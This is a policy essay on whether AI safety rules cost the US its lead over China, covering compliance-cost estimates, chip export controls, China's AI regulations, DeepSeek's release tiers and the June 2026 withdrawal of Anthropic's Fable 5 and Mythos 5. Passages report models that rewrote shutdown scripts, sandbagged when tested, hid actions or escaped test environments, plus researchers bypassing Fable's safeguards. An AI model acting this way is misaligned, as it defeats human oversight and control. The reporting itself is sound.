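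He based his estimate of testing costs on METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities. He put their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries. He expected training OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for the requirements he expected next, third-party audits and chips that report their location.

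If rules raise the cost of training by a fraction *t*, the home country's compute advantage falls from *A* to *A*/(1 + *t*). With *A* = 10 and *t* = 0.02, it falls to 9.8. Alexander does not convert this loss into time, but it can be calculated from his figures. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, and each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a 2% increase in cost sets American developers back by three to six days.

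An earlier estimate was also low. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) estimated that mandatory testing before release would cost less than 0.5% of upfront training costs. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a good set of tests would cost about $235,000, which was 0.12% of the $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4.

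The two percentages are similar only because Alexander assumed tests about a hundred times more expensive and training runs more than a hundred times more expensive. Both are rough guesses from outside the companies. Alexander's answer also depends heavily on the size of the training run. For a developer spending $1 billion on training, $25 million of tests would add 2.5% to the cost. His tenfold allowance for staff time and delay raises that to 25%, which would reduce a tenfold advantage to eightfold.

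Even 1% probably overstates what the law adds for the leading companies. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. A company that would have spent the $25 million anyway pays only for the extra reports and the lawyers who check them.

### Krishnan's objection about friction

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's premises but rejects his conclusion. He mainly objects that safety work can't be separated from the rest of a company. Engineers wait for approvals, managers avoid projects that might raise questions, and the ambitious young researchers whom AI companies want to hire may not want more compliance work. For example, he puts Facebook's legal department at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5% of the staff, but thinks it strains the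 business by far more than 2.5%.

Alexander replied in the Strange Loop Canon comments that his estimate already included this friction. The people he consulted had raised it from 0.1% to 1% because of complexity, personnel and delay, so adding friction again would count it twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he himself saw it as a structural limit on how fast a company can move. He was willing to accept 1–2% as the extra cost but still expected a larger loss of speed.

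Alexander is right about the double counting if his contacts' estimate was reliable, but it was an informal guess, and Krishnan offers no measurement of his own. Suppose American developers are a year ahead. If the rules slow all their work by 2%, they lose about a week of their lead each year. If the rules slow it by 20%, they lose more than two months a year, and the lead is gone in five years. Krishnan's argument therefore holds only if friction is many times larger than the direct cost. That is possible in a bureaucratic company, but his Facebook example does not show that friction is that large.

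The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of that trend. SB 53 had been in force for ten months by then, and any friction it caused was too small to show in the pace of frontier progress. This single result is decent evidence from practice against a large slowdown from disclosure rules, but progress might have been even faster without them, and the result is little evidence about the effects of heavier duties.

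Krishnan also worried that modest rules would create an apparatus that keeps growing, and events since then support him. California dropped independent audits to get SB 53 passed, and a year later Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for auditing AI models, StateScoop reports. Hochul said in September that New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. People who think the current laws are too weak will welcome this growth, but it makes a law's initial cost a poor guide to its later cost.

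Alexander also argues that safety rules might lengthen the American lead. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights, which could make Chinese espionage harder, and chips that report their location would help catch smugglers. Krishnan replies that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that theft does not seem to be driving Chinese progress. Neither shows that the effect is large. Better security for weights would also do nothing to stop distillation, which needs only access to the model's answers.

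### How far ahead American developers are now

A tenfold advantage in compute has given American developers a shorter lead than Alexander's figure of one to two years. In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated from its index that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

At 14 points a year, each point on the index is worth about 26 days. Claude Fable 5.2's record was five points above the previous high, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a Chinese developer that matched GPT-6 Astra today would be about four months behind. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led these models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December.

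Comparisons of American and Chinese models can understate or overstate the American lead. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead in development is probably longer than their lead in products. Comparisons of open-weight models leave out any Chinese developer that keeps its best weights private.

American companies' much larger supply of compute gives them a lead of only a few months, partly because they use a large part of it to serve customers. Chinese developers can also read American research and learn which approaches have worked before spending money on them. Seven months is therefore a better starting point than two years for judging a strict rule, though the four-to-fourteen-month range shows that it is not exact.

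### Licences and limits on growth

The 9.8 calculation covers rules that make training more expensive, but a licence can be cheap and still take a long time. Suppose the government charges $25 million to review a model and takes six months to decide. On a $25 billion training run, the fee reduces the compute advantage from 10 to 9.99. But if American companies are seven months ahead, the delay leaves the model they are allowed to sell only one month ahead. The right model for a rule like this is Krishnan's limit on speed, not Alexander's tax.

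If a rule limits growth in training compute, how quickly the home lead shrinks depends on how fast each side expands. If home developers multiply their compute by *H* each year and foreign developers by a larger factor *F*, an initial *A*-fold advantage lasts ln *A* / ln(*F*/*H*) years. The figures below are hypothetical and start from a tenfold advantage.

| Yearly growth allowed at home | Yearly growth abroad | Years until the compute advantage is gone |
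|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 1.7 |
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.3 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 10.3 |

The American compute advantage has so far given American models only a short lead, so foreign models could catch up in quality before foreign compute does. Even so, the table shows roughly how long a mandate could last. A freeze uses up the whole compute advantage in less than two years. The American rule is the same in the second and third rows, but it can last about three times as long when foreign developers grow more slowly.

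Alexander does not claim that his estimate covers safety rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially. He thinks such rules may come, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage. Fear of China would then be a relevant objection to a safety proposal. He notes that most advocates of a full pause want it to be mutual.

Alexander is more worried about rules on using AI than about rules on building it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. A trillion-dollar company can absorb the cost of testing a model, but a small clinic might decide that using AI isn't worth the trouble. He believes China is counting on faster adoption, for example in factories and drones, to make up for weaker models. If he is right, a country could protect its lead in models and still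 fall behind in using them.

### Slowing a rival that the law cannot bind

American regulators cannot order DeepSeek to pause, but they can make it harder for DeepSeek to buy chips by regulating its suppliers. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips, relies mainly on a Taiwanese manufacturer, but the rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology.

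The size of that effect depends on enforcement and on what Washington chooses to sell. Alexander cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projected how much compute each country would add in 2026.

| Scenario | American additions compared with China's |
|---|---|
| No chip sales and no smuggling | 31 times |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 times |
| Washington permits sales of advanced chips | About 2 times |

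Cutting the compute advantage from ten times to two has the same effect on the ratio as a safety rule that made training five times as expensive. No American state has passed a rule anywhere near that expensive. The comparison is inexact because the projections cover compute added in one year, while Alexander's tenfold advantage is a total built up over many years, which new chips would take time to change. Still, a legislator whose main concern is the lead over China should care far more about chip sales than about SB 53. Alexander points out that some prominent opponents of safety rules, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, have favoured selling more chips.

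US policy has since moved towards allowing sales. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The next month, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is a generation older than the chip under discussion when the Institute made its projections, so the result probably falls between the second and third scenarios. Much depends on how many licences officials grant and how many American chips Beijing lets its companies buy. In September 2026, Amodei asked Washington to reverse this policy and stop selling advanced chips to China.

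Smuggling weakens the controls further. Alexander writes that chips reach China through buyers in Singapore and Malaysia, and that the American enforcement agency has only about $50 million a year to spend on the problem. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in the largest data centres.

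Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers that contain the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export rules, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, as Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). His testimony makes it harder to deny that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how many chips get through, and the difference between 31 times and 10 depends entirely on that number.

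Some scholars doubt that the chip export controls work. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that they pushed Chinese companies to stockpile chips, rent computing power abroad and train more efficiently. He cites DeepSeek, which reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to one that cost American companies roughly $100 million, though he grants that its full development costs were probably much higher. He also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation from the controls. But the study counted patents, which chip companies can keep filing while AI companies run short of chips. Krishnan notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called access to more chips his biggest barrier. His statement is better evidence about Chinese AI developers than patent counts, because he runs one of those developers.

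Export controls can therefore give a national mandate more time, but they do not make foreign models safer. A Chinese developer with fewer chips may have even fewer to spare for testing. The controls may also make Beijing less willing to cooperate, as its reaction to Amodei's plan suggested.

### Whether a lead of a few months is worth protecting

The comparison so far assumes that losing the lead would be a serious harm. Abiri, a law professor, disputes this. He argues that sacrificing regulation to win a race makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than hurried deployment destroys.

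He cites Stanford's AI Index on the lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024. Both gaps narrowed despite the American advantage in compute. Part of the convergence is an artefact of old tests, because two models that can answer nearly every question will get nearly the same score. Epoch AI's broader index, which adds harder tests as models near top scores on the old ones, still showed Chinese models months behind.

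Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies is weaker. He notes that the median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and gave the agency more resources. That is a good argument for staffing an AI regulator properly, but it doesn't show that companies move faster with a review than without one, and a ten-month wait would be longer than the average American lead in AI. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do hold companies back. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, which he says added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hit small banks hardest.

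Two other law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), attack the idea of a race more directly. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that AI competition has no finish line, and that a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals speed up too. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Distillation also spreads knowledge. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They also don't expect commercial success to lock customers in, because users can easily switch models.

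Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades. Countries have kept such leads in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that make advanced chips, because those depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. They also consider recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A leader whose advantage compounds in this way might never be caught. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. They think a rival whose own systems reached the same stage would soon catch up.

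A defender of the race can accept nearly all of this and still care about a few months, because a temporary advantage can be useful. If a new model can find security flaws in widely used software, a government that has it six months early can fix those flaws in its power grid and hospitals before an adversary gets a similar model. If models can improve themselves, each month would matter more, since a short head start could cover a large jump in ability. And if chips do become the bottleneck, the country that controls them has the kind of industrial lead that Arbel and Tokson agree can last. On this view, a wise government would give up some of its lead for testing, since a model that escapes its developer's control helps no one, but would hesitate to give up all of it.

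If Chinese developers owe much of their speed to copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less than the formulas above imply. But companies that can reproduce a new method in four months, with little help from its inventors, may also be able to invent the next one. No American slowdown has yet lasted long enough to show whether they can.

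## China's own rules for its AI developers

Chinese AI developers have binding duties, although opponents of AI regulation in the United States often assume that China leaves its developers alone. In May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, responded in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States during that time. However, China's rules relieve competitive pressure on an American company only if they burden the models it competes against.

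### The rules in order

China first regulated recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news and products people see online. Rules adopted at the end of 2021 required companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In late 2022, the regulator added rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media ("deep synthesis") that required companies to label content that could mislead people.

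The Chinese central government issued its most demanding rule, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in response to ChatGPT. It took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", which rules out calls to overturn the socialist system and much else. They must also prevent discrimination, protect personal information and respect intellectual property.

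The April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final text requires one only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023). A general chatbot is almost certainly such a service. By the end of 2025, companies had filed more than 700 models with the regulator (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*).

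Since September 2025, China has required services to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter enforcement in 2026, driven partly by the labelling duty.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains China's first statutory article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening "risk monitoring, assessment, and security supervision", in the English wording of Chambers' *Key Points of China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments*. The article sets no standard that developers must meet. The amendment also raised fines for breaking cybersecurity duties and widened the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). China had no unified AI law when the legislature passed the amendment, according to Caixin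 Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025).

Regulators have instead kept adding narrow rules. One of the newest covers AI companions and bans virtual-partner services for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The Supreme People's Court has also issued an opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, but under the official commentary, providers are expected to take more care as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, summarises both).

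### What one chatbot needs before launch

A Chinese company that builds a general chatbot for the country's public must train the model on data from lawful sources and get consent to use personal information unless another legal ground applies. If it pays people to label data, it must write labeling rules, train the labelers and spot-check their work.

The company then asks the finished model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. Sheehan reports that the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. It can't pass by refusing all discussion of politics, because the technical standard published in 2024 allows it to refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions. Sheehan says the training data goes through similar screening.

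Chinese AI developers file a security assessment and their algorithm with the regulator. Early on, some companies waited several months after filing, and others moved from chatbots to industrial uses of AI after seeing the requirements.

After launch, the company must display its filing number, label what the chatbot generates and handle complaints. If it finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model (for instance by retraining it) and tell the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm, and regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to fix a violation.

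According to a University of Cologne blog, China's rules for companion chatbots also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The service must undergo a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and once it has a million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

### Models that need no approval

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train its most capable model and use it for its own research without filing it with regulators. California's SB 53 also covers internal use. The Chinese exemption is a serious gap for anyone worried about AI systems that speed up AI research or escape control, since either could happen before a public release.

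The measures also don't cover sales abroad. A Chinese company that sells a bank in Brazil access to a model over the internet needs no approval for that sale. Beijing may soon restrict some foreign deployments through separate export controls, which two ministries proposed for 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology, but excludes access through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software usually uses to send requests to a model.

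The outright bans in that draft are narrow. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. These controls would protect Chinese secrets, but they would not delay the Brazilian bank's model or make it safer.

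The rules are less clear for open-weight models. The measures regulate services, so a company that only posts weights has a good argument that it doesn't have to file. Anyone who turns those weights into a public chatbot in China would have to. Large developers usually do both, so they must file the version they offer to the Chinese public. But no binding rule required them to prove that the downloadable version was safe in the hands of a foreign hacker. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That could change, since Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open weights, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

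China is strictest with foreign services, and its regulator can have them blocked if they break the rules. This shelters Chinese developers at home, which matters for the comparison with the United States. A Chinese company can spend three months on a political-content test without losing its Chinese users to ChatGPT.

### Political content and loss of control

The binding rules mostly concern a model's output. The 2023 measures prohibit output that endangers national security, which could cover instructions for a weapon. But the filing test was not designed to detect whether a model can break into a power company's network or resist being switched off, and a model with those abilities can still give acceptable answers to every question about subversion.

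Official guidance now covers those dangers in some detail. On 14 September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, written under the internet regulator's guidance. The committee describes reports of models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of others that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Some reportedly broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people might be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of its progress.

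The committee acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open models and that a developer can't repair every copy. It calls for work towards common norms on catastrophic risk. Its concerns are close to the dangers listed in SB 53, and American safety researchers would recognise nearly all of them.

The framework is guidance, however, and it makes innovation the first priority. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. Such guidance can matter more in China than its legal status suggests, because regulators often leave the details of binding rules to technical standards. Still, a developer can ignore the framework's passages on loss of control without breaking the law.

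China may later impose binding duties. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that in November 2026 officials described planned legislation and safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, partly in response to fears that AI could escape human control. The reports gave no timetable. Rules on development could close the gap for internal models if they require more than good record-keeping.

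### What China's catch-up proves

Sheehan notes that when the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind American ones and seemed likely to fall further back. The filing process slowed some launches, but Chinese companies still went on to produce models that could compete with American ones and ran more efficiently. In early 2025, DeepSeek's success cut the value of American technology stocks by hundreds of billions of dollars.

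The larger of his two explanations is that policy matters much less than capital, research talent and computing power. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build at scale. He thinks the same factors explain why American companies, with far more capital and compute, have regained some of their advantage over the past year. Lawfare, an American national-security publication, offers some support, reporting that almost every AI researcher its contributors spoke to in China complained about a shortage of advanced compute.

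Sheehan's other explanation is that regulators adjusted quickly. Officials describe their approach as "small, fast, flexible". They wrote narrow rules, reused tools from earlier ones and met companies often enough to learn how the technology worked. He writes that they understood algorithms only crudely in 2022 but enforce the rules more sensibly after years of reviewing test results.

The 2023 measures went from draft to final version in only three months, and the law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final version more tolerant of immature services. The companion rules also softened between draft and final text. These changes are decent evidence that a regulator can correct itself without years of delay. They also suggest that Beijing worried about the burden of its own rules and reduced it, as a critic of regulation could fairly point out.

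Sheehan does not claim that regulation caused the catch-up, and a comparison over time cannot show that it did no harm, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done without the rules. If they gained nine months on their American competitors under the rules but would have gained twelve without them, the comparison would look just as encouraging. It also leaves out the companies that gave up on chatbots in 2023, because they have no models to compare.

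The effect of China's filing rule is hard to isolate because too much else changed at the same time. Chinese developers learned from American releases, chip controls held them back, and the state invested heavily. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes a government that directs infrastructure spending, channels money through state-owned enterprises and tries to keep many competitors in the market. It counts 15 Chinese organisations that have published the weights of an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four American ones. State support on this scale could easily hide the burden of a filing rule.

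The Chinese rules also did not limit training, so a laboratory waiting months for approval to launch one chatbot could work on the next in the meantime. China's record therefore provides considerable evidence about pre-release tests but almost none about a limit on training or a waiting period for internal use. Sheehan's conclusion that regulation and competition are compatible holds for the rules China had, but it does not show that a cap on training would be compatible with competition.

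Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that if the United States was waiting for China to be cautious before being cautious itself, China already was. In their comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, they count China's security assessment as an enforced review of frontier models before release. The assessment does take place before release, but it mainly covers content, and a company can pass it without showing that its model is safe from catastrophic misuse. They also cite Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip as a sign that China is not putting the AI race above everything else, though a government that wanted to win a longer race with its own chips might do the same.

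### What Chinese developers do voluntarily

Chinese companies have gone further than the law requires. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that December. Alibaba later published a report on its alignment work, red teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and content screening, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

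Moonshot made a bigger sacrifice with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. To limit misuse, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which made the model worse at hacking. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* summed up the change as "Kimi curbs cyber offense".

Removing training data suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse, because a user cannot restore a missing skill just by switching off a filter. A determined attacker could still train the model on hacking material. The case is mildly encouraging evidence about competition, because Moonshot gave up some ability without any law requiring it.

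DeepSeek published a broader policy on 3 December. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company will assess the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will test every model it plans to open-source, and will do so without the safety filters that protect its online service, because downloaded copies don't include them.

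In a recent Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's safeguards and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those safeguards.

DeepSeek will sort models into three tiers within each area of danger.

| Tier | Ability compared with existing models | Condition for releasing the weights |
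|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but behind the closed frontier | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or beyond the closed frontier | Committee approval and proof of a sufficient safety margin |

The tiers depend on what competitors have released, which is a weakness. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a cyberattack test and DeepSeek has one that scores 65, which puts it in L2. If another company then releases an open model that scores 80, DeepSeek's model falls to L1, although it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that withholding a weaker model achieves little once a stronger one is available. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.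 A binding rule with fixed thresholds would solve this problem, in China as in the United States.

The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the company's own teams, and it invites outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with revenue. Independent results are mixed so far. Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse improved in early 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated.

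### How much this relieves American companies

China's binding duties and those in California overlap less than the number of Chinese rules suggests.

| | Binding rules in China | California's SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Official clearance before release | Required for public chatbots in mainland China | None |
| Political-content test | Required | None |
| Catastrophic-risk assessment | Guidance only | Published summary for each new frontier model |
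| Models used only inside the company | Exempt from the 2023 measures | Regular risk summaries to the state |
| Reports to the authorities | Illegal content | Critical safety incidents |

A Chinese testing delay could offset an American one only if both affected the same sales. The subject of the tests hardly matters for competition, since two months of political-content testing delays a model as long as two months of biosecurity testing. But China's requirement applies to launches in mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services. A Chinese developer can sell in the United States or Brazil without waiting for approval at home. It may choose to wait anyway, and the tests take some staff time, but this is a small and unreliable offset.

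Disclosure duties do little to hurt American companies' ability to compete, but a long release delay or a cap on capability would hurt it a great deal, and Chinese law currently does almost nothing to offset that. Beijing has required a review before release for three years, which weakens the political objection that it would never accept one. It could make tests for cyberattack ability and loss of control a condition of filing, using a system that has already processed hundreds of models. American companies would benefit much more if this condition also covered open-weight models and sales abroad.

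## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

China's rules barely slow the models that compete with American ones abroad, so an American delay could send customers to Chinese companies. The US government unintentionally created a rough test of this in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take its two strongest models off the market for 18 days while Chinese companies kept selling theirs.

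### The order and its lifting

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

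On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer but kept its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on sale.

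Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Anthropic thought the concerns were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the company is right, the order withdrew a product and left the ability to find these flaws on the market, because Lutnick had no power to withdraw Kimi.

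On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale the next day.

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and this blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops harmless coding requests more often and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, to warn it quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. No other developer had to match these promises. Anthropic asked the government to turn such rules into strong regulation, "applied equally across frontier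 model developers".

### Why American customers lost access too

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export law doctrine of "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The restrictions therefore covered a Canadian programmer in Ohio as well as one in Toronto.

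Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Asking users for passports would have solved only part of the problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that many requests reach a model through a customer's own software or an autonomous agent. An American bank might have a lawful account but employ a contractor from Brazil. Anthropic had an hour and a half to comply, so its only safe course was to shut the models down for everyone.

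The law probably did not allow the order. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. The government's best reply is probably that remote access makes distillation possible. According to Harvard Law Review, this is unconvincing because export rules don't treat compiled software as a release of its source code merely because someone could laboriously reverse-engineer it. One customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order.

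In its effect on competition with China, the order was nearly the opposite of a market-access condition, because it restricted what an American company could sell to foreigners while leaving foreign companies free to sell to Americans.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

The most widely discussed evidence of leakage comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article on a personal website, compares vendors' weekly shares of the tokens users sent. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the order to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, rose from zero to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but adding together the Chinese vendors' shares in its table gives a different impression.

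| Share of OpenRouter tokens | Week of the order (9–15 June) | Two weeks later (23–29 June) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| OpenAI and Google | 11.6% | 11.8% | +0.2 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| **Five Chinese vendors together** | **67.6%** | **65.8%** | **−1.8** |

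The five Chinese vendors' combined share fell by 1.8 points after the order. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent together lost more than Z.ai gained, so GLM's rise does not show a net shift to Chinese vendors.

The table can't rule out such a shift either. The listed vendors account for nearly all traffic in the week of the order but only 95.2% two weeks later, which leaves 4.8% for vendors the article doesn't list. If all of those were Chinese, the Chinese share rose by three points, almost as much as Anthropic lost. Even if we generously assume that the order caused every change in the table, the leakage rate could be anything from below zero to nearly 100%.

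The individual figures have problems too. Anthropic had 19.1% in the week before Fable came out, so about half of its later fall only reversed the gain from the launch. The article's own daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day, so Z.ai's share in the week of the order was roughly 1.3%, not zero. Z.ai gained more than five times as many tokens as Anthropic lost, so most of its new traffic probably came from other vendors or from new work. The article also puts GLM-5.2's release one day after the ban, although its own chronology puts them four days apart, and it dates Fable's return to 3 July instead of 1 July.

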